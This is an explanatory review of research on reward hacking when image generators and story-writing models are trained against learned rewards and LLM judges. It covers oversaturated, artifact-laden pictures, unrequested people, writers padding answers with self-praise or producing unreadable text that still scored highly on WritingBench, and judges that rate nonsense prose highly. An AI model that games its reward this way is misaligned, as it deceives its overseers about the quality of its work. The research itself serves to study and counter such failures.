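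- HPS, a version of CLIP trained on human choices to predict which picture people would prefer
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the picture
- ORM, a language model that can read images, trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours. The HPS score and a separate aesthetic score rose, but the colours became unrealistically saturated and the generator got worse at drawing the right objects in the right places. Shortly after step 1,200, the scores collapsed. With GDino and ORM, the generator learned to draw simple scenes centred on the requested object. These images matched the prompts better but were less varied and realistic, and scored lower for beauty.

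The generator also drew broken shapes with each of the three rewards. Tennis rackets had impossible forms, people had duplicate limbs, and one human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then trained on HPS and GDino together. The scores improved more steadily, but the pictures were still too saturated and still contained broken shapes. To find out why, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged that one contained such flaws, called artifacts, and the other did not. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the picture without artifacts. ArtifactReward is the detector the researchers built afterwards.

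| Reward model | Sound picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, so HPS would decide those pairs in a combined reward. Adding rewards together can correct a flaw only if at least one of them reliably detects it.

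Training a generator to raise one score can also lower others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. Its CLIP score rose by 7.3 percent, while two scores for human preference fell by 2.8 and 4.4 percent. They then developed a method for improving several scores together. About 48 percent of the pictures made with this method beat the original generator's on two scores at once, but only 17 percent did so on four.

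### Adding an artifact detector

ArtifactReward needed only about 200 labelled pictures. Hong and colleagues used an existing model that reads images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and changed only the question they gave it, not its weights. A program collected the pictures the model had misclassified, used a language model to suggest better wordings, kept the wordings that worked best, and repeated the process. The original question was whether the image had unrealistic artifacts. An optimised version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

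The score is the probability of the answer "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "no" has a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the picture scores 0.75.

The researchers added this score to each of the earlier rewards and trained again. The table shows results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures. Each arrow goes from the WISE score after training without the detector to the WISE score after training with it.

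| Reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |
| Four rewards together | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

The HPS row is a clear case of reward hacking. Without the detector, training made the pictures more beautiful by GPT-4o's ratings but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. With the detector, realism rose well above the original level, but much of the gain in beauty disappeared. Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to less exaggerated colours. If they are right, GPT-4o also rates pictures with strong colour more highly, so its ratings don't show which pictures people would prefer.

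The smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, started from a lower level, and HPS alone improved it on all three ratings, raising realism from 0.36 to 0.45. A reward that the generator can exploit may still improve a weak generator.

The detector's question doesn't include the user's prompt, so the model has to infer from the picture alone whether a bear's head on a human body was intended. The detector might therefore mark down imaginative pictures, such as the lion made of autumn leaves that Ren's method produced.

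### Unrequested people and drift towards animation

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 using their own reward model, DiNa-LRM. They also tracked PickScore, a reward model not used in training. Both scores rose at first. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the DiNa-LRM score levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes when the prompt mentioned none. It also drifted towards an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt asked for a realistic picture.

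Kao and colleagues saw a generator add unrequested people to its images too, after 500 steps of training on HPSv3. When prompted for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, it added a person, and HPSv3 gave the picture a high score. The researchers also found that standard reward models put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast and sharp detail.

This training had mixed effects on how well the generator followed instructions. For short prompts, its score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 percent on the TIIF benchmark but fell from 61.0 to 58.8 percent on another, UniGenBench++. Its score on the style part of UniGenBench++ fell from 87.6 to 81.2 percent.

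HPSv3 scores finished pictures, while DiNa-LRM scores the compressed form that the generator uses internally. But both were trained on the same collection of human choices, HPDv3. The tendency to add people may therefore come from those choices, and a different kind of network might not remove it.

### Why an average score favours these features

A reward model combines the tastes of many viewers, judging pictures for many prompts, into a single score. If people choose the brighter of two pictures 60 percent of the time, whatever the prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the brighter picture a score 0.41 higher. The reward model learns this preference well because nearly every comparison provides some evidence about brightness. It learns much less about whether a hat should be conical, because few comparisons provide evidence about that. The generator also gains more from brightness, which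 raises the score on every prompt, than from skill at drawing conical hats, which helps with very few.

Training then turns a mild preference into a rule. In this example, people chose the darker picture 40 percent of the time, perhaps because some of them like muted colours. But the brighter picture still scores higher for everyone, so the generator maximises its reward by never producing the darker one. The reward model also takes the prompt as input and could learn that a night scene should be dark, but only if the data contain enough examples.

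The training data also provide little evidence of how much contrast or sharpness is too much. They mostly compare ordinary pictures, among which a little more of either may usually look better. If few pictures were sharp enough to look ugly, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as the generator sharpens its pictures past the point where they look ugly.

Another cause, according to Ba and colleagues, is that some prompts allow higher scores than others. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score differed from prompt to prompt. A good picture of a hat and a snowball may score lower than an average portrait. Once the generator draws the hat and snowball well, it can raise its score further only by adding something the prompt didn't ask for, such as a person.

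They blame training methods that subtract every prompt's reward from the same constant target, but the constant can't be responsible, because changing it wouldn't change the direction of training. A more likely cause is that training keeps pushing for higher scores after the generator can no longer earn them by making better pictures. Their remedy addresses this by giving each prompt its own targets, taken from the best-scoring pictures the generator has produced for it. In their human evaluations, the resulting pictures won nearly 80 percent of comparisons.

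### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimize. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy return than another but a lower expected true return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

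A pair of rewards can be unhackable for two uninteresting reasons. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only possible reasons if the set of possible policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in probabilities.

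The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. It also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on history and that each policy's actions depend only on the current state. Under these assumptions, the result holds however the environment behaves. It covers the set of all such policies, the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

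An invented example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose a generator can draw three pictures whose true values are 0, 6 and 10, and the proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 3 and 10. A generator that always draws the middle picture has a true value of 6 and a proxy score of 3. A generator that draws the worst and best pictures equally often averages 5 on both. Switching from the first generator to the second therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. To avoid this, the proxy would have to get the relative distances between the pictures right as well as their order.

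Safe simplifications of a reward can exist when the number of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though cleaning the kitchen earns nothing, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

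They stated that, for finite sets of policies, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent, provided at least two policies differ in their visit counts. A policy's visit counts measure how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. A set of only two policies therefore fails. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a non-trivial proxy must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable.

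Image generators choose at random, and training can change their probabilities by tiny amounts, so they resemble the case in which safe proxies don't exist. Keeping the generator close to its starting point doesn't change this, since the policies within a given distance still include an open set. But the result is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any reversal in the ranking, however slight or unlikely to be reached in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the definition too restrictive, because it accepts only a rescaled copy of the true reward.

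### How far to optimise

Since a flawed proxy can still help, it matters how far training can go before it starts to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this in language models. One reward model, which they called the gold standard, stood in for people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised against these proxies, and watched what happened to the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve:

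gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it was trained on. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. The gain falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4, and beyond that the result is worse than no training.

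In their experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. Liu and colleagues found that KL constraints helped delay reward hacking in image generators. Both findings could be true, because a penalty can slow how fast the model moves along the curve without changing the curve's shape.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the same rise-and-fall curve fits methods that train directly on human choices, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

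Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. In their simplified model, true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to any one prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the data support a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations. A KL limit of 2 restricts the gain to 2 standard deviations. Raising the limit to 20 would allow 6.3, but the data would still cap the gain at 3.3, and further optimisation would mostly exploit errors in the proxy.

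Gains grow very slowly with more data. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40 percent over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The researchers only selected or reweighted outputs that a language model had already written, so the law still needs testing with human judges and full training.

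### Rewards made of written rules

AutoRubric-T2I, a method by Kao and colleagues, replaces the single learned score with a list of written rules. From 256 human choices between pairs of pictures, a vision-language model generates possible reasons why people might have preferred one picture, and turns these into general rules. Another model checks each picture against each rule, and its probability of answering "yes" is the picture's mark on that rule. The reward is a weighted sum of these marks.

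The weights come from the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The method then finds pairs that the weighted rules still rank wrongly and writes new rules to explain them. It runs for ten rounds and keeps at most 20 rules per round.

On choices from a benchmark that neither had trained on, the rules agreed with people 62.5 percent of the time and HPSv3 59.4 percent. On HPSv3's own kind of data, HPSv3 was well ahead, with 74.0 percent against 63.9. Training a generator on the rules worked better than training it on HPSv3:

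| Training reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Thirty graduate students also compared pictures from four generators for each of 20 prompts. They chose the one from AutoRubric-T2I 44.8 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

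The rules make the reward's preferences readable but don't remove them. In one published list, learned from HPSv3's data, the largest weight, 1.52, goes to realistic and sophisticated lighting, such as cinematic light. The rule that a picture should include every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Suppose one picture gets 0.9 for lighting and 0.2 for objects, and another gets 0.4 and 0.9. On these two rules, the well-lit picture scores higher, 1.47 to 1.06, although it probably leaves something out. Other rules on the list also reward following the prompt, which may be why the trained generator still improved at it. Another rule explicitly favours atmosphere over literal accuracy when a picture looks much better overall.

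A designer can see these priorities and change the weights if they disagree, which is much harder with HPSv3. The method still bases its standard of quality on the 256 choices, and it relies on one model to explain those choices and another to apply the rules.

### Comparison with paintings one person likes

The designer Surya Narreddi and Cameron Franz used one person's taste, instead of an average, to train a language model, Qwen 3.5, to paint watercolours by writing programs (Narreddi, 2026, *Training AI to Paint with Code*). A typical prompt is for a peach-coloured hibiscus. The model writes code for a library that imitates brushes, a browser runs the code to produce a picture, and GRPO updates the model using the picture's reward. A person can then edit the code to change details.

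Their first reward added up nine signals. It levelled off at about 0.65, and every picture was the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. For five of the signals, language models judged qualities such as technique, depth and match with the prompt. These five made up almost half of the reward, but they correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.95, so they were largely measuring the same thing. Code length made up another third, and after 30 steps it no longer distinguished one attempt from another. HPSv3 still varied usefully but counted for only a tenth.

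The judges had also been scoring pictures from zero to ten, and nearly all the scores were close to zero. Narreddi and Franz replaced the scores with comparisons. A judge now sees the new painting alongside two reference paintings and decides which is the best hibiscus watercolour. To build the pool of references, Narreddi rated 1,664 generated images by hand as "love", "okay" or "nope". The pool contains 581 of these images, including 117 rated "love".

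The new reward gives 60 percent of its weight to the share of comparisons won, 30 percent to HPSv3, and 5 percent each to checks that the code works and has a suitable length. If a painting passes both checks, scores 0.5 on HPSv3 and beats one of the two references, its reward is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55. If it beats both, its reward is 0.85.

Training reached 0.65 three times faster than before and kept improving, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens, or word fragments, to under 2,000. But the two rewards measure different things, so reaching 0.65 sooner doesn't prove that the paintings were better. The stronger evidence for the change is that the old reward had stopped distinguishing between attempts.

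The comparisons stopped the scores from bunching together and gave the model a specific standard to beat. That standard comes from Narreddi's ratings, and a language model still has to decide which painting wins. Narreddi next wanted to train a reward model on the ratings to score new paintings without the references, but the project didn't get that far. The comparison score also has a ceiling, so a painting that beats both references gets full marks on it whether it is slightly or far better.

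## Stories trained against learned judges of writing

A language model can write thousands of short stories overnight, far more than any editor could read, so reinforcement learning needs an automatic judge. The judge can be a reward model trained on people's choices, as with pictures, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to score or compare stories.

### Learning from Reddit votes

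*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges agree with readers. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. Each pair consists of two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training judges and 2,480 for testing them.

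Raw vote counts favour early stories, which have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a gap of at least 25 percent. Winners were still longer than losers in 65 percent of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until neither side tended to be longer. When they skipped the timing rule, a small reward model never exceeded 65 percent accuracy, despite having many more examples. When they skipped only the length balancing, it reached 70 percent and strongly preferred the longer story.

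| Judge | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the pairs (8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, untrained for this task (8 billion parameters) | 58% |

The trained model gives each story a single score, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as the reward models for pictures. The off-the-shelf judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

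The votes reflect some qualities of the writing. A simple model using only 32 interpretable features predicted 61 percent of the choices. Stories did better if they had witty dialogue, commentary on their own telling, or a main character who reflected on their own feelings. They did worse if they had sustained first-person narration or long passages about an invented world. Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a joke. One 50-word winner describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then reveals that she is in the shower. But votes also depend on when an author posts and how well known they are, and voters who like punchlines may undervalue a quiet story.

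A judge used for training has to score stories written by models, and the results on these are much weaker. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the model's best pick to its worst only 56.4 percent of the time. The 64 stories may have been similar in quality, but the reward model had also been trained only on stories by people. It scored between 47 and 54 percent on four of five benchmarks made mostly of machine-written or edited text, and 67 percent on the fifth.

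### Critiques and comparisons

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge that compares two answers to a request. The judge writes criteria suited to the request, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. It earned +1 for giving the higher score to the answer people had preferred and −1 for the opposite, with a smaller reward if the preferred answer led by less than 2 points. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour an answer for its position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave the first answer the higher score about 60 percent of the time.

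The method trains a writer by having it produce a group of answers to one request, then picking one of them at random as a reference. The judge compares every answer with the reference. An answer gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise, so the method doesn't need to calculate a group average. Because the reference comes from the current batch, the standard rises as the writer improves.

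Sometimes the reference is so poor that nearly every answer beats it. If 13 of 16 answers win and 3 lose, the advantages add up to 10, or 0.63 per answer. The method discards this group because the average exceeds the cut-off of 0.6. It would keep a group with 9 wins and 7 losses.

Jia and colleagues applied this to a 32-billion-parameter base model that had not been trained on example answers, and called the result Writing-Zero. They also trained the same base model with GRPO and a conventional reward model that gives a single score.

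| | Single-score reward | Writing-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with people on creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Writer's score on the researchers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Writer's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average length of an answer | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of self-explanation | 417 | 58 |

Models score the writer on both tests, and the results conflict. The model trained on the single score got the highest WritingBench mark of any model tested, although many of its answers had become unreadable. Jia and colleagues crossed out the mark as a probable result of reward hacking. They trusted their own test more, whose scorer was trained on human judgements of answers to the same requests.

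Self-explanation is text in an answer about how well that answer meets the user's request. It made up 22 percent of the average answer from the single-score model and 4.5 percent of the average answer from Writing-Zero. These percentages are based on lengths that Jia and colleagues report without a unit, which could be tokens or Chinese characters.

One request was for a farewell card to a cat that had lived with its owner for 15 years. A model trained on the single score offered several versions and then explained how their details deepened the emotion. A model trained with the critique-writing judge, the better reward, wrote only one poem but still added a five-point account of its design.

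Oddly, the less accurate judge produced the better writer, perhaps because the two judges made different kinds of mistake. Random errors slow learning, whereas a judge that consistently scores long explanations higher trains the writer to produce them. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error. However, the experiment changed both the judge and the training method, so it can't show which helped.

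### Learning from screenwriters

A second group at Alibaba came closer to separating the two. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations and choose one from each pair. The labels recorded only these choices, so the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write an analysis of each pair. They kept about 1,400 analyses that agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation came first, and trained a judge to imitate those analyses.

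Reinforcement learning then improved the judge further, using the remaining pairs and other pairs on which several language models agreed. Confident mistakes and unconfident correct answers counted one and a half times as much as usual. Confident correct answers counted half as much as usual, since the judge had little left to learn from them.

On 500 new pairs, the finished judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1 percent for a single-score reward model of the same size as the judge. The researchers used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer, comparing each story with a random one from its group, as Jia and colleagues had done. They also trained a version that differed only in using the single-score reward. The version trained with the critique-writing judge won 62.7 percent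 of direct comparisons between the two, which suggests that the choice of judge matters even when the training method stays the same.

Fein and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reasoning made their judge less accurate. When it simply named the better story, it was nearly as accurate as their best reward model, but when they trained it to write an explanation first, its accuracy fell to 72 percent. The results may differ because their judge only imitated explanations by GPT-4.1, while the judge trained on screenwriters' choices was also rewarded for reaching the right answer. The amount of data could matter too, since the single-score model did well with 43,827 pairs and badly with a few thousand. An explanation may help most when there are too few examples to learn a preference directly.

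### Checking instructions separately

Some parts of a writing task can be checked exactly. Suppose a client wants an advertising slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. A 20-word slogan is useless to the client, but a judge of literary quality may still rate it highest.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, combine a quality score with a check on such instructions. At Tencent, they trained a reward model on 200,000 human choices, and had a second language model turn each request into a checklist. An answer that fails any item loses enough points to put it below the group's average. The smallest sufficient penalty is

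penalty = (n × (best failing score + margin) − sum of all scores) / (n − number failing)

where n is the number of answers in the group. Suppose three slogans score 7, 8 and 4 for quality, and the one with 8 is too long. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. The long slogan drops from 8 to 4 and the average from 6.33 to 5, so only the slogan that scored 7 gets a positive advantage. A fixed penalty of 1 would have left the long slogan above average, and training would have encouraged it.

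The table shows what different rewards did to a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Quality on WritingBench | Wins against the best reference answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Quality score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Instruction checks only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

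When trained on the quality score alone, the model became worse at following instructions, and its answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. The gains are somewhat uncertain because Claude models produced the scores in the two quality columns, and unreadable text scored highly on WritingBench in the Writing-Zero experiment. RLMR also discards groups of answers that offer little to learn from. Without that filter it scored 7.34 on WritingBench, so much of its lead over simple averaging may come from the filter.

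The checklist enforces only the requirements it lists. If the client sets a word limit, it can stop the model from gaining reward by writing too much, but it doesn't make the quality score a more accurate measure of which slogan is better.

### Rubrics for prose

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, such as plot or characterisation. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a language model scores a text on every item of a rubric, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible. A story that scores 4 out of 5, 7 out of 10 and 3 out of 5 earns a reward of 14/20 = 0.7.

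If the scoring fails, the text gets 0.4. This keeps training running, but a text that broke the scorer would get a higher score than one rated 0.3.

Rubrics can also transfer an expert's judgement to a cheaper grader. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to study an expert evaluator's scores and write a rubric that helps a weaker model reproduce them. The two graders need to agree only on the advantages. If the expert gives three stories 4, 6 and 8 and the weaker model gives them 6, 7 and 8, GRPO calculates advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22 from both sets of scores.

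In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) do without a separate expert, relying on the idea that it is easier to recognise a good story than to write one. To test this, they had a model write several stories and choose the one it judged best. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen stories higher on average than single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

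They then used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each prompt, the writer produced eight stories. The judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for that criterion was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. With three criteria, a story that wins 4 of 7 comparisons on the newest, all 7 on the first and none on the second scores 0.5 × 4/7 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.54.

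The schedule comes from an experiment in which models were trained on a single criterion for 200 steps. They kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same rise and fall when a model was trained on a proxy reward. The schedule adds a criterion to change the target before the decline begins.

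Motwani and colleagues also tested the comparisons and the growing rubric separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 judged stories by the trained 4-billion-parameter model better than stories by the original model.

| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each story alone | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories. Gradually adding criteria helped only when combined with comparisons, and then by about 4 points, though the benefit was larger in a rating on another benchmark. The method also needs many more comparisons as groups grow, from 28 per criterion for eight stories to 120 for sixteen.

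### How people rated the stories

Writing-Zero, RLMR, the screenwriter judge paper and Rubric Curriculum RL also report human comparisons of their results. The table shows how often readers preferred the trained system.

| Trained system | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 | Its starting model | 28% |
| Writing-R1 | The same model trained on a single score | 17% |
| RLMR | Training on the quality score alone | 45.5% |
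| RLMR | Training on the average of quality and checks | 33.5% |
| Model trained with the screenwriter judge | Its starting model | 72.4% |
| Model trained with the screenwriter judge | Standard training on a single score | 66.8% |
| Model trained with the screenwriter judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Its starting model | 70.5% |

Writing-R1 is a version of Writing-Zero that started from a model already trained on example answers. People did not rate Writing-Zero itself, so only models' scores support its reported improvement. The percentages for Writing-R1 are low because readers called most pairs equal. Against its starting model, it won 47 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 106. Against the single-score version, it won 28 and lost 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

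The abstract of *RLMR* gives a higher figure, a win rate of 72.75 percent in comparisons by experts. This equals 45.5 plus half of the remaining 54.5, so Liao and colleagues may have counted ties as half a win, which would be correct only if RLMR never lost.

The evidence for Rubric Curriculum RL is stronger. Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs, and all three agreed on 70.8 percent of them. But they compared the trained model only with its starting point, so their ratings don't show whether the gradual rubric beats a fixed one.

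Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only strong outside model used for comparison in these studies. It lost 59.1 percent of comparisons, won 25.4 percent and tied the rest. None of the comparisons in the table included a human-written story.

### Rubrics learned from expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared models directly with human experts, beginning with academic prose. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the two versions. When asked simply which was better, they chose the replacement between 63.5 and 84.6 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote it and which judged. When the judge used a rubric whose instructions GPT-5.6 had designed, the replacement scored higher every time.

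The researchers assume that the published sections are better, and conclude that the judges are at fault. Training against such a judge would then move a model further from expert writing. Their remedy is to learn a rubric that ranks the experts first:

1. Collect expert texts and have the current model write competing versions.
2. Write instructions for producing rubrics, and use the resulting rubrics to score both sets.
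3. Show another language model the cases where the expert lost, and have it revise the instructions to widen the experts' lead.
4. Train the writer on the learned rubrics, then repeat the process with its new texts.

In the first trial, the researchers revised the instructions using only eight papers and tested them on five others. The experts' average score on the five rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

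The original rubrics listed every claim, method and result that a section might mention. A model could score well by putting the whole paper's content in the introduction, while an expert lost points for leaving material to later sections. The learned rubrics rewarded concision, careful selection and details that belonged in the section.

Li, Jin and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on sections from 561 papers. They evaluated each writer on three sets of learned rubrics and ranked the writers by their lowest scores, to make it harder to score well by exploiting one rubric. GPT-5.6 judged the writing instead of the model that had supplied the training reward, and their model ranked first. They also applied the method to stories and Wikipedia articles, and report large gains over standard training for all three kinds of writing.

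A rubric may reward whatever distinguishes human writing from machine writing, rather than what makes writing good. For example, if experts used fewer adjectives than the model, a rubric could raise their scores relative to the model's by penalising adjectives, even though some sentences need them. The researchers instructed the model that revised the rubric to look for real differences in quality and avoid superficial ones, but this still relied on a language model to tell them apart.

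### Do raters set a ceiling?

Li, Jin and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on rankings by non-experts is limited by their judgement. If readers can't tell a very good story from a great one, their rankings contain no information about the difference, and if they prefer the worse one, training makes the writing model worse.

Raters can probably sometimes recognise writing better than their own, since many people who could not write a good novel can recognise one. The rubric experiment by Motwani and colleagues provides limited support for this. The judge was a copy of the original writer, yet professional annotators preferred the trained writer's stories.

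Many raters together can also be more accurate than any one of them. If each of eleven readers has a 60 percent chance of picking the better story, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. But if most readers overrate surprise endings, adding more of them makes that error more consistent. The limit therefore depends on what raters can recognise and which mistakes they share, rather than on how well they write.

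Others think the main obstacle is a lack of effort. AI companies have concentrated on mathematics and code, where rewards are easy to check, and may have trained their models on too little good writing. Li, Jin and colleagues partly agree. They think standard reinforcement learning is enough even for superhuman writing if the reward improves, and they note that expert prose is already abundant.

The experiments give this view some support. A few thousand choices by screenwriters were enough to train a judge that agreed with other screenwriters' choices more often than Gemini did. Eight papers were enough to reverse a judge's preference for machine-written sections. That judge's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to detect the relevant differences. Examples of expert writing helped to supply the criteria it lacked.

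This makes it unlikely that anything in principle prevents models from writing as well as good human writers. It is harder to assess whether models can surpass them. The Meta method stops when rubric learning can no longer find a gap between the experts' writing and the model's. At that point, the expert examples cannot show which of two even better texts deserves the higher reward, and someone would have to judge them without an example to follow.

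A more direct test of the ceiling would train the same writing model twice, once on choices by ordinary readers and once on choices by experts, and have other experts compare the resulting stories. None of these studies did this. The screenwriter project comes closest, but it varied the kind of judge rather than the people whose choices the judge learned from.

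## Literary nonsense, authorship and judgements that depend on context

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's models give high marks even to prose that means almost nothing, whereas the long explanations that some judges overrate at least mean something.

Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. He asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One contained "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", followed by photons whispering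 prayers, and the models rated it highly.

The effect appeared in models from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. It persisted when Heilig turned on reasoning mode, in which a model works through a question before answering, so this did not reliably expose the nonsense. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

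Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT called some of his exact test phrases a "literary experiment", and took this as a sign that OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. The model may instead have been trained on text that included his article. In either case, it had learned about particular phrases, and other nonsense still received high ratings.

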